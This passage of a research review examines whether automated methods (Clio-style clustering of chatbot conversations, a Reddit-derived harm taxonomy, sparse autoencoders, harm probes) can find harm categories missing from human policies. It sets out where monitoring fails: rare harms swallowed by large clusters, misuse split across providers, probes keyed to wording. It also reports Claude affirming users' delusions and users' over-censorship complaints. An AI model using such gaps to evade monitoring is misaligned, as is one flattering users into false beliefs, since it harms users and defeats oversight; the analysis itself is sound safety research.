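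The unit can also be everything that one user does. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system for monitoring Claude when it operates a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises hundreds of those summaries together, usually for a single user. The second summary can show whether a request to click a button on a website is more likely to be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

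Some coordinated harms are hard to establish from text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. That is fewer than 700 per account. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times.

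Clustering could reveal the repetition in a distillation attack, but a large business using a standard template might produce similar repetition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, Anthropic identified the companies behind the attacks from IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and reports from industry partners. A text-only detector has no access to this information.

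### Looking for harms that nobody listed

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for unanticipated risks before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy already banned.

Sumers and colleagues came closer to finding a gap. They gave their system a list of potential harms but told it to flag other obviously harmful behaviour too. It flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which the list did not explicitly cover. But the list was written for one product, and Anthropic's policy does ban weapons development. The model presumably recognised the danger because it had learned about explosives from human writing, so the category did not emerge from usage data alone.

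Observed misuse can still change a policy. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section on breaking into computers and networks, and cited an earlier company report on malicious uses of Claude. The section probably added detail to an existing category, since Anthropic's researchers were already describing requests for hacking techniques as likely violations that spring.

That description comes from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which clustered the values that Claude expressed. The researchers took 700,000 conversations from one week, kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement, and had Claude name the values behind each reply. A few of the 3,307 values were undesirable, such as "dominance" and "amorality", and most of these appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 31 each. The researchers reported them to Anthropic's safety teams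 as signs of possible jailbreaks. Like the persona features in the previous section, these labels describe the character of the replies rather than the subject of the request. They led to possible violations of existing rules rather than to a new kind of harm.

The best candidate for a category missing from Anthropic's policy comes from *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). They searched 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 for cases in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user or take over personal decisions. About 1,140 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

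In one cluster, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In another, it agreed that users were prophets or gods. In a third, it wrote romantic messages for users to send and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

A person who asks Claude whether they are being followed breaks no rule, and the harm comes from Claude's answer. A usage policy mainly governs what users do, so it has no obvious place for this kind of harm. Some of the lists that Egal and Taskin audited come closer to covering it, with categories for emotional dependence on an AI system.

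But clustering did not discover this category, because Sharma and colleagues had already defined the three types of harm, partly in response to reports of delusional beliefs after long chats. Claude then rated each conversation for each type, and the researchers clustered descriptions of what had happened at each level of severity, which gave them the subtypes. If they had clustered all 1.5 million conversations by topic, the ones with these harms would probably have been scattered among conversations about relationships, work and religion. User feedback would not have revealed the problem either, because users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

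### When the question creates the category

In August 2026, Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and reported on a trial in which outside researchers used it. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took part. Each group wrote its own questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some clusters revealed policy violations, which Anthropic passed to its safeguards team.

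Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how the method can find harm where there is almost none. If Claude is asked what went wrong in a conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will name a problem every time. The prompt for naming clusters adds to this effect because it includes an instruction to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Ordinary legal guidance can end up in a cluster called "uncredentialed legal advice". Anyone comparing cluster titles with AILuminate would take that for a rediscovery of its specialised advice category.

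The cluster boundaries are also unstable, since two runs on the same data give different clusters. Anthropic merges clusters that are too small to release, so some clusters combine unrelated activities. About 10% of conversations cover several topics, but each goes into only one cluster. The high accuracy figures in the original paper apply to questions about topic, not to questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Before treating an emergent category of harm as real, researchers should at least check that it reappears in a second run and with a more neutral question.

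Anthropic altered or removed fewer than 5% of the clusters in each study, mainly those describing how users had got around its safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the public data a poor source for finding categories of jailbreak technique.

### Five conversations in a million

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Suppose a harm occurs in five of a million conversations, and an analyst sorts the million into 10,000 clusters of about 100 each. Even if all five end up in the same cluster, the other 95 conversations in it are about something else. Claude reads 50 summaries from the cluster before writing its title, and there is a 97% chance that they include at least one of the five. But Claude is instructed to write a title that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two, so the title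 will describe the other 95.

Adding clusters may not help, because k-means minimises the total squared distance between conversations and their cluster centres. If the five conversations lie close together, 10 units from their current centre, giving them their own cluster reduces this total by about 5 × 10² = 500. Splitting a cluster of 10,000 harmless conversations into two equal halves, with averages 1 unit either side of the centre, reduces it by 10,000 × 1² = 10,000, so k-means would split the harmless conversations first. An average of five conversations per cluster would require 200,000 clusters, far too many for an analyst to read.

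Privacy rules make the problem worse in research runs, because Anthropic discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could leak from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. If a behaviour appears in five conversations per million, an analyst would need ten million conversations to expect 50. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar system with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Its language model summarises each cluster from keywords that several conversations share. Anthropic switches off the minimum size when it uses Clio for safety work, but the problem with k-means remains.

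A rate of five per million can still mean a lot of harm. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues use as an illustrative volume for a chatbot, that rate would produce 500 cases a day.

Screening the conversations first makes rare harms easier to find. If a screen for dangerous chemicals reduced the million conversations to 1,000 and kept all five harmful ones, their share would rise from 0.0005% to 0.5%. But someone has to choose the screen, so this works only for harms in an area people already suspect. Coordinated abuse can also be too small to form a cluster. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because it could reveal how much activity a network could carry out undetected.

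Clio also can't establish what a user intends. Tamkin and colleagues point out that it may not detect misuse when someone splits it across requests to different models. For example, a fraudster could ask one company's chatbot to write a polite letter in the style of a bank and another company's chatbot to explain how refunds work. The first request would join a cluster about business writing and the second a cluster about banking. Grouping conversations by account, as in the spam case, would not connect them, because each company would see only one of the requests.

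## What categories emerge from people's own accounts of AI harm?

Rowe and colleagues built a taxonomy of AI harms from 18 months of Reddit posts in which people described their own experiences. Many people affected by AI systems describe experiences on social media that a chatbot company's logs don't capture. The logs contain what users typed, but rarely what happened to them afterwards, and they contain nothing from people affected by an AI system they never used, such as a job applicant rejected by screening software.

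### From 5.7 million posts to 12 categories

A single language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, did nearly all the reading:

1. The model screened 5.7 million posts from 1,000 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), dated January 2025 to June 2026, and kept about 575,000 that it judged to be about AI harm.
2. It coded each of these on six points, including who was affected, how severe the author seemed to find the harm, and which AI capability was involved. It then summarised each post in two or three sentences, using both the text and the codes.
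3. It extracted short concepts from the summaries, such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement", and merged similar ones in batches of 200 until about 43,000 remained.
4. The researchers ranked these by how many posts they came from and gave the model the top 20,000 in one prompt, with instructions to organise them into a two-level hierarchy.
5. The model assigned each post to every category that clearly fitted.

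The whole process cost about $3,500 and produced 12 categories with 47 subcategories:

| Category | Share of posts | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| **User frustration** | 45% | Low-severity annoyances |
| **Hallucinations and inaccuracies** | 16% | Failure to follow instructions |
| **Psychological distress** | 14% | Anxiety about AI |
| **Technical glitches and outages** | 14% | Software bugs and crashes |
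| **Platform governance and moderation** | 14% | Over-censorship |
| **Privacy violations** | 13% | Exposure of personal information |
| **Bias and unfairness** | 12% | Algorithmic management of gig workers |
| **Financial harm** | 11% | Job displacement |
| **Autonomous agents and devices** | 9% | Smart-device malfunctions |
| **Misleading content** | 8% | Deepfakes |
| **Cybersecurity** | 2% | Prompt injection and jailbreaks |
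| **Intellectual property** | 2% | Imitation of artists' styles |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many posts belong to several categories.

Fraud, privacy, intellectual property and self-harm also appear in the lists that guard models use, but the Reddit taxonomy has no category for weapons, hate speech or the sexual exploitation of children. This is unsurprising, since guard models are meant to block harmful requests, while people on Reddit mostly complain about what an AI system did to them and are unlikely to report their own misuse.

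### The MIT crosswalk in both directions

In the crosswalk described earlier, the Reddit taxonomy at least partly covered 21 of MIT's 24 subdomains of AI risk. It did not cover power centralisation, environmental harm, or AI welfare and rights. Rowe and colleagues found posts on the topics that their taxonomy missed or only partly covered, but too few to form categories. They attribute this to Reddit's focus on everyday experience, and over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person posting.

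The screening rules may also have contributed. The researchers included hypothetical harms only if the post clearly expressed anxiety, dread or distress. A post calmly arguing that AI will concentrate power in a few companies could therefore fail the screen, while one that expressed fear about the same subject would pass and probably join the subcategory "AI-Induced Anxiety and Existential Distress", which has about 41,000 posts.

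Rowe and colleagues also name four harms they consider absent from MIT's list: algorithmic unfairness to gig workers, the use of people's data for training without consent, the burden of adopting AI too early at work, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. But their crosswalk table links the first three to MIT subdomains. For example, it matches the gig-work subcategory to both unequal performance across groups and declining job quality.

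The finer category can still be useful, even though MIT's list covers the harm. Delivery drivers complain of pay algorithms they find deceptive, and one reported accepting an order at 2.45pm, being told to collect it by 2.43pm and then losing punctuality points. A regulator of delivery apps would learn more from a category for such cases than from a general one for inequality.

In a fuller count from the same table, seven of the 47 subcategories have no MIT match, either directly or through their parent category. Four of these are kinds of user frustration, and the others are companion grief, anxiety about AI, and predatory lending with automated debt collection. This count may be too high, because the coders looked for a match for each MIT subdomain, not for each subcategory. Harassment by automated debt collectors, for example, could arguably fall under MIT's subdomain for fraud, scams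 and targeted manipulation.

Other subcategories divide the subject differently from MIT's. Rowe and colleagues note that MIT treats privacy as one category, while they divide it into four subcategories. Yet their crosswalk matches only three of the four to MIT's privacy subdomain, and places training without consent under MIT's subdomain on the devaluation of human effort. Deepfakes match subdomains in three MIT domains (toxicity, misinformation and malicious use). In *HarmProfile*, deepfakes appeared under several preset subcategories, but the Reddit pipeline pooled all the posts, and deepfakes formed their own category.

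### Grief for a chatbot

Companion grief is the most persuasive addition. It accounts for about 8,500 posts (1.5% of the total), more than half of them from three subreddits about ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) reports similar complaints outside Reddit, in negative app reviews with phrases such as "bring back old C.AI", though a reviewer could write that out of annoyance rather than grief.

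An earlier study, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), found this kind of grief in Reddit discussions of seven chatbots. It quoted a user who compared a model update to watching a friend being "slowly lobotomized". The study treated this as emotional overreliance, and MIT's list also has a subdomain for overreliance. Companion grief could therefore be a new category or a consequence of a harm already on the lists.

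If the harm is users' attachment to a model, developers should discourage it, but if the harm is the sudden loss, they should give users notice and let them export their chats. One user in Rowe and colleagues' data rejects the attachment interpretation, saying they never wanted an AI friend and simply missed the old model's tone. A separate category for sudden loss seems justified, because a policy on overreliance would not cover how to retire a model.

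Rowe and colleagues say the effects of such changes were visible in their data within days. But they traced the surges using a taxonomy built from all 18 months of posts, so this doesn't establish that the category would have emerged from the posts available in August 2025. They also ran the taxonomy stage on 12 months of posts, so comparing the two versions could show which categories appeared only with more data.

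### Whether frustration counts as harm

The largest of the 47 subcategories, with 99,458 posts, is "Low-Severity Annoyances and Minor Inconveniences". It includes formatting faults and wordy answers, and is defined as having a negligible effect on users' work. A badly formatted answer hardly meets Rowe and colleagues' definition of harm, which is a setback to someone's interests, autonomy or lived experience.

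The paper gives a reasonable explanation for the size of the frustration category. People who suffer another harm are often frustrated as well, so a post by someone wrongly banned from a service could fall under both frustration and another category. But the paper acknowledges that many of the posts are routine complaints that matter less to policymakers.

The frustration category is probably also a product of loose screening. Two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had kept and found that 35 were about AI harm, a precision of 0.70. At that rate, about 172,000 of the 575,000 posts would not be about AI harm. The researchers expected to remove such posts later, when sorting them into categories, but only 21,629 were labeled "Other". Roughly 150,000 irrelevant posts may therefore have received a named category, and frustration would fit many of them.

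Everyday malfunctions also dominated the earlier Reddit study. Li and colleagues sorted reports under the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI defined by NIST, the US standards agency. On average across the chatbots, 61.3% of reports concerned whether the system was valid and reliable. Under that framework, unreliability is itself a problem, whereas most harm taxonomies would include it only if it led to something worse, such as dangerous medical advice. The frequency of complaints can't settle which approach is better, since a product team would want the frustration category but a regulator might reasonably leave it out.

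### How accurate the screening and labels are

The screening model's reported recall, the share of harm posts that it kept, was 97%. This figure comes from a sample of 50 kept and 50 rejected posts, in which the model kept 35 of the 36 posts about AI harm. In the full collection, however, it rejected about nine posts for each one it kept. If one in 50 of those 5.2 million rejected posts was about harm, as in the sample, the model missed about 100,000 harm posts, and its recall was nearer 80%. This estimate rests on a single missed post, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 99%.

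Two researchers checked the 129 category labels that the model had assigned to 60 posts, chosen so that every category appeared at least once, and judged 89.2% of the labels correct. This is a good result with 59 possible labels, but about two examples per category are too few to tell which categories are reliable. The check also didn't cover labels that the model missed. And a label can be correct even if the post doesn't describe a harm, as when "workflow friction" describes a slow app.

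Before discussing their answers, the two researchers agreed on only 71.7% of the posts when judging whether all, some or none of the labels were right. Cohen's kappa was 0.31, although kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same. The 89.2% figure therefore depends on a consensus that another pair of reviewers might not have reached.

### How independent the taxonomy is

The prompt that produced the taxonomy contained no existing list of harms. But human categories could have entered earlier, through the six-point coding scheme, which Rowe and colleagues based partly on the categories of two incident databases. The model used these codes when it wrote summaries, and it later extracted concepts from those summaries.

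Some category names resemble the codes. One code recorded severity as high, moderate or low, and the largest subcategory is "low-severity" annoyances. Another code listed "digital or physical actuation" among AI capabilities, and one of the 12 categories is "Autonomous Agent, Tool Execution and Digital Actuation Risks". The resemblance could be a coincidence, but few Reddit users would use the word "actuation". Extracting concepts directly from the posts would show how much the codes influenced the categories.

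Gemini's training data probably also included many harm taxonomies. An easy way to test their influence would be to prompt Gemini for a two-level taxonomy of AI harms without showing it any posts. If it produced most of the same categories, the ones it drew from the posts would be weak evidence of what Reddit users experience. Broad categories such as privacy and bias would probably reappear, while gig-work pay and companion grief seem more likely to depend on the posts.

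A different model might have drawn other boundaries. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, gave eight language models the same samples of workplace interviews and asked each to devise categories. The models' average number of subcategories ranged from 15 to 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate subcategories for working hours, recovery time and stress, among others, while GPT-4.1 had one for the intensity of work and another for switching between tasks. Each model devised only one set per topic, so some of the variation may be random. Still, the numbers 12 and 47 probably reflect the choice of Gemini as well as the harms people described.

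Tamme and colleagues also had all the models apply the same categories. Repeated runs of one model agreed more closely than different models did, with average scores of 0.78 to 0.91 against 0.66 to 0.72 on a scale similar to kappa. A taxonomy that reappeared when Gemini repeated the task would therefore be stable, but another model might still produce a different one.

People who name clusters can also introduce their own concerns. *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps* (2026) applied the label "Emotional Dependency, Parasocial Attachment" to a topic with the words "chat", "bot", "response", "friendly", "text" and "user", which could equally come from satisfied customers.

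The choice of data limits the Reddit taxonomy further. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers chose the 1,000 subreddits by their share of AI-harm posts in May and June 2026, so the sample could be missing communities that discussed a harm intensely in early 2025 and then moved on. Cutting the concepts from 43,000 to 20,000 also removed the rarest ones. Clusters of chatbot conversations have the same problem with rare harms.

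### Incident reports and other witnesses

Incident databases, which collect mostly news reports of AI failures, could provide a comparison that depends less on who uses Reddit. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes two earlier studies that derived categories from such data, one on ethical issues in particular applications and the other on which AI tasks are prone to which failures. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) built its categories from a larger collection of incidents, but they describe how organisations responded, not what harm occurred. None of these is a close counterpart to the Reddit taxonomy. A new taxonomy would also not be easy to score, because *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that no taxonomy has labels for the entire AI Incident Database, one of the main collections.

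Incident reports help explain why the Reddit taxonomy omits power centralisation. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assign incidents to MIT's 24 subdomains. The 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator covered 22 of these subdomains. Power centralisation accounted for 40 incidents, or 2.1%, a larger share than companion grief has on Reddit. The focus on large companies may have raised this figure, but the result suggests that the category is missing from the Reddit taxonomy because of who was writing and what the screen kept. The models had to choose from MIT's list, so the coding could not have revealed a category missing from that list.

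People may also fail to report a harm because they don't notice it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 US adults for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* and found that participants widely recognised failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of problems that began earlier, such as how developers had collected their data. Reddit users discuss training without consent in about 8,100 posts, but the survey suggests that this number understates how many people the practice affects.

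The gap can be wider when the harm impairs a person's judgement. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports collected by a support group, 95 from people who said a chatbot had harmed their mental health and 90 from relatives, friends and others close to such people. Loss of insight, meaning the person no longer recognised that something was wrong, appeared in about 22% of first-hand reports and 60% of second-hand ones. Social isolation appeared in about 31% and 84% respectively.

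The two groups described different people, and relatives may have come forward mainly about severe cases. The form for relatives also asked directly about isolation. But all four reports of a death by suicide came from someone other than the person who died. A screen for complaints would also miss posts by people who believe that a chatbot has revealed a great truth, because they are more likely to post about the discovery than about a harm.

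## When the categories differ, is the fault in the human list or the method?

A cluster that matches nothing in a policy may be a harm its writers overlooked or a pattern the algorithm created. It may also be a real pattern that the policy has no reason to follow, because people write policies to decide what to do, not to group similar texts. Only an overlooked harm is a reason to change the policy.

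### The case for human blind spots

People rarely test for harms that nobody has named. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 cover only well-understood risks, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of a familiar risk, such as new jailbreaks, and five cover problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but safety testers tend to ignore. Only two are designed to find risks that nobody had anticipated. Just 72 of the 210 (34%) state which risks they leave out.

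These figures describe benchmarks, not policies. But benchmarks built to fill an existing list rarely include anything outside it, so testing with them can easily miss a gap in a policy.

Lists can also fall behind the technology. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) groups the risks of AI agents at work into 15 categories and compares them with ten existing classifications, including MIT's. It says the older lists have gaps because they were not designed for the organisational and operational problems that agents bring into a workplace. Grief over a discontinued AI companion is a similar case, since few people could have suffered it before companies sold such companions.

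Some comparisons find no important gap. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies say about AI in their annual reports, checked its list of ten risk categories by having a language model label 100 passages without seeing the list. The model labelled 96 of them and produced 107 different labels, which the researchers merged by hand into eight themes. Six themes match categories on the list, and the other two, data governance and model ethics, are close to existing ones. The researchers conclude that their list omits no major risk in the sample.

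This is somewhat reassuring, but the test was lenient. There were 107 labels for 96 passages, so nearly all the grouping happened when the labels were merged, and the people who merged them presumably had the ten categories in mind. Human annotators had already marked the passages as being about risk, so a harm they failed to recognise could not have appeared. The sample was also small enough that a risk found in 1% of passages would be missing from it about 38% of the time.

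### Why the data allow more than one grouping

The case against the method starts from the fact that clustering requires choices that the data cannot make. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved a version of this. The theorem is about methods that receive only the distances between items and return a grouping. It sets three conditions, each of which seems reasonable:

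- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the grouping.
- **Richness:** for every possible grouping, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** if items in the same cluster move closer together and items in different clusters move further apart, the grouping stays the same.

No method can satisfy all three. In the simplest case, there are only two texts and one distance between them. Scaling can turn that distance into any other, so a scale-invariant method must always group the texts or always separate them. But richness requires it to group them at some distance and separate them at another.

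With more texts, the conflict is about how fine the categories should be. Take a collection of texts about fraud, hacking and self-harm. By richness, some distances lead the method to put fraud and hacking together and self-harm apart, and other distances lead it to form three clusters. Consistency turns each result into a general rule, because tightening the clusters or moving them apart can't change the answer. Suppose the rules are:

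- The method forms two clusters if texts in the same cluster are at most 10 apart and texts in different clusters are at least 100 apart.
- It forms three clusters if texts in the same cluster are at most 5 apart and texts in different clusters are at least 50 apart.

Suppose that texts on the same subject are 1 apart, fraud and hacking are 10 apart, and self-harm is 100 from both. The method forms two clusters. If we multiply every distance by 5, to get 5, 50 and 500, it forms three. But scale invariance requires the same clusters both times. If the rules used other numbers, suitable distances would lead to the same contradiction.

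AILuminate puts fraud and hacking under one hazard, while other human lists separate them. Every real clustering algorithm settles such questions by giving up some desirable property. For example, k-means with a fixed number of clusters gives up richness, which is the ability to produce any possible grouping, because it can't return a different number of clusters.

Many researchers think consistency is too strict. Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, point out that the permitted movements can split one cluster into two. For example, all the fraud texts might move closer together while card fraud and insurance fraud each shrink into a tight group. A fourth cluster would then be sensible, but adding one would violate consistency.

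They therefore require the grouping to stay the same only if the best number of clusters does. They find that number with a form of the elbow method. For each number of clusters k, they divide the lowest possible loss with k − 1 clusters by the lowest with k, using a loss such as the total squared distance from the cluster centres. The best k has the largest ratio. If the lowest losses for one to four clusters were 1,000, 800, 100 and 80, the ratios for two, three and four clusters would be 1.25, 8 and 1.25, so the best number would be three.

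With this change, the three conditions are compatible. Single linkage, an algorithm that repeatedly joins the two clusters with the closest pair of points, always satisfies them. K-means satisfies them on well-separated data, for instance if every text is more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own, and the largest cluster is at most one and a half times the size of the smallest. Data that well separated would usually have a silhouette score above 0.7, far higher than that of the pooled benchmark prompts. Harm categories also tend to differ in size by much more than a factor of one and a half. Cohen-Addad and colleagues also summarise an earlier reply to Kleinberg, in which Ben-David and Ackerman avoid the contradiction by applying the conditions to a score for the quality of a grouping instead of to the algorithm's output.

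The theorem therefore doesn't prove that clustering is hopeless, but the relaxed conditions don't determine a single correct grouping. The researcher still chooses the objective function, and single linkage and k-means can both satisfy the conditions while dividing the same texts differently.

The researcher also chooses the distances, which the theorem takes as given. Even a flawless algorithm could sort the nine requests in the first section by either row or column, depending on the embedding, so a mismatch with a human list is not by itself evidence that either the list or the method is wrong.

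### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start training from random numbers set by a seed. If SAEs found the categories a model really uses, different seeds should produce nearly the same categories.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each feature has one set of weights that determines when it is active and another that determines what it adds to the reconstruction. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if both sets of weights matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, and 42% in the much smaller Pythia 160M. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared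 in none of the other eight.

A feature found in only one of two SAEs can still have a clear meaning. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted the feature's activity well. The closest available match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A harm feature could also be easy to interpret but fail to reappear when the SAE is trained with another seed. If the 30% rate applied to Safe-SAIL's 309 pornography features, only about 93 would reappear. However, the rate varies considerably with the model and the design of the SAE.

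Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. These results probably differ from the earlier ones partly because the SAEs were smaller, with 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as SAEs grow. The matching rule was also looser, because it used only one of the two sets of weights.

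The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them made little difference to the reconstruction. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. This suggests that a feature for threats is more likely to reappear with a different seed than a feature for a particular spelling. However, unstable features were also active less often than stable ones, and harm is rare in ordinary text, so harm features may be unstable too. Researchers would need to test them directly.

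SAEs from different training runs can also represent the same subject but divide it into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space. Suppose one SAE has separate, perpendicular features for threats, insults and slurs, and another has a single feature that combines all three equally. The combined feature has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of the separate features, so it would count as unshared. Both SAEs would support a category for hostile language, but a researcher who had trained only the first might wrongly conclude that the model divides hostility into three.

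The usual quality checks don't reveal this problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, a language model could still write high-scoring descriptions of the features. The instability showed up only when they repeated the SAE training, and most of the features didn't reappear.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that two SAEs will learn the same features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of its features had a strict match in that SAE, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens. Two SAEs trained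 on the full 500 million tokens would presumably differ as well, so 29% may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

Similar overall structure can be equally misleading. Grandien and colleagues found that their hierarchies of image features had similar numbers of features and links across three seeds, but those numbers could stay the same even if the categories changed. One hierarchy put angels under birds, probably because of the wings.

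### Harm or wording

A category can be stable and still be about something other than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, suspected that probes for harmful prompts were mainly learning how such prompts are written. They trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, using harmful prompts from BeaverTails and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Its accuracy was 100% on new prompts from the same two datasets, but it detected only 16.5% of the harmful prompts in the HarmBench benchmark and 21.7% of those in the AdvBench benchmark. Probes for six other models detected only 10.5% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

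The researchers then trained naive Bayes, a very simple classifier that uses only how often words and short phrases occur. When they tested it on the kind of data it was trained on, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Harmful and harmless prompts in these datasets evidently differ so much in wording that a probe's near-perfect score shows little about whether it has learned anything beyond wording. The naive Bayes result doesn't show that the probe learned only wording, though, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

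A better test removes the harm but keeps the form. GPT-4o rewrote the harmful prompts with innocent content, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. It then paraphrased these harmless rewrites in a different style. The table gives the share of AdvBench prompts that probes classified correctly at each stage. The correct answer is "harmful" for the originals and "harmless" for the other two versions.

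| | Original prompt | Harmless rewrite | Paraphrase of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the harmless rewrites, and nearly all of those errors disappeared when GPT-4o changed the phrasing. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Part of the effect may come from the rewriting, because "Make a bread" is odd English and GPT-4o's paraphrases might resemble Alpaca's instructions. But these results would be hard to explain if the probes had mainly learned to recognise harm.

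The models themselves did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked whether prompts were harmful, the three models in the table answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. The models had the information needed to identify harmful prompts, but the probes had learned an easier distinction.

Other probes do pick up more than wording. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested probes on prompts from a source they had not used in training. The probes' AUROC was between 0.873 and 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word frequencies. *Structured but Silent* (2026) found a similar advantage outside harm detection, for probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. On queries with misleading wording, these probes were right 79% of the time and the text-based classifiers about 62%.

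These results conflict less with *False Sense of Security* than they seem to, because AUROC measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, while the 16.5% depends on the probe's threshold. A probe can rank the prompts well and still miss most of the harmful ones if its threshold is wrong for the new data.

For the main test in *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in similar form. Probes for five models, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on ordinary test data and between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. They usually scored the harmful request higher than the legitimate one in the same pair. But at the threshold that had worked on the ordinary data, they flagged 69–99% of the legitimate requests.

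New probes that Schwarz trained on labelled pairs could make the distinction in all three models tested. The choice of harmless examples therefore strongly affects what a detector's "harmful" category means. The category may mean "about weapons or hacking" when the harmless examples are cooking questions, but it has to mean something closer to harm when they are legitimate security work.

### Categories made for decisions

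Even a perfect reading of the text would not reproduce every policy category. Schwarz writes the policy label as

H = h(T, I, C)

where T is the text, I is the person's intent and C is the context, such as their role and whether they have permission. As with the earlier questions about network security, a method that sees only T may reasonably put requests from an engineer who analyses malware and an attacker who adapts it in the same cluster. Neither the cluster nor the policy would be at fault.

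The law can also treat similar texts differently. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but not adult pornography. A policy has to separate the two however close an embedding places them.

The categories also differ because a method that groups texts by similarity does not account for severity, such as whether a mistake could kill someone or would waste an afternoon. Human lists often handle severity badly too. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. The other 22 rely on the authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

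How often a harm appears is a poor guide to how severe it is. Yu and colleagues cite estimates from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, in which sexual content makes up 5.93% of queries, more than 100 times the share for self-harm (0.05%). As with rare conversations in Clio, k-means would probably split sexual content into several clusters before giving self-harm its own. A company still needs a self-harm category, because the right response is support or a helpline number, and a simple refusal could make matters worse.

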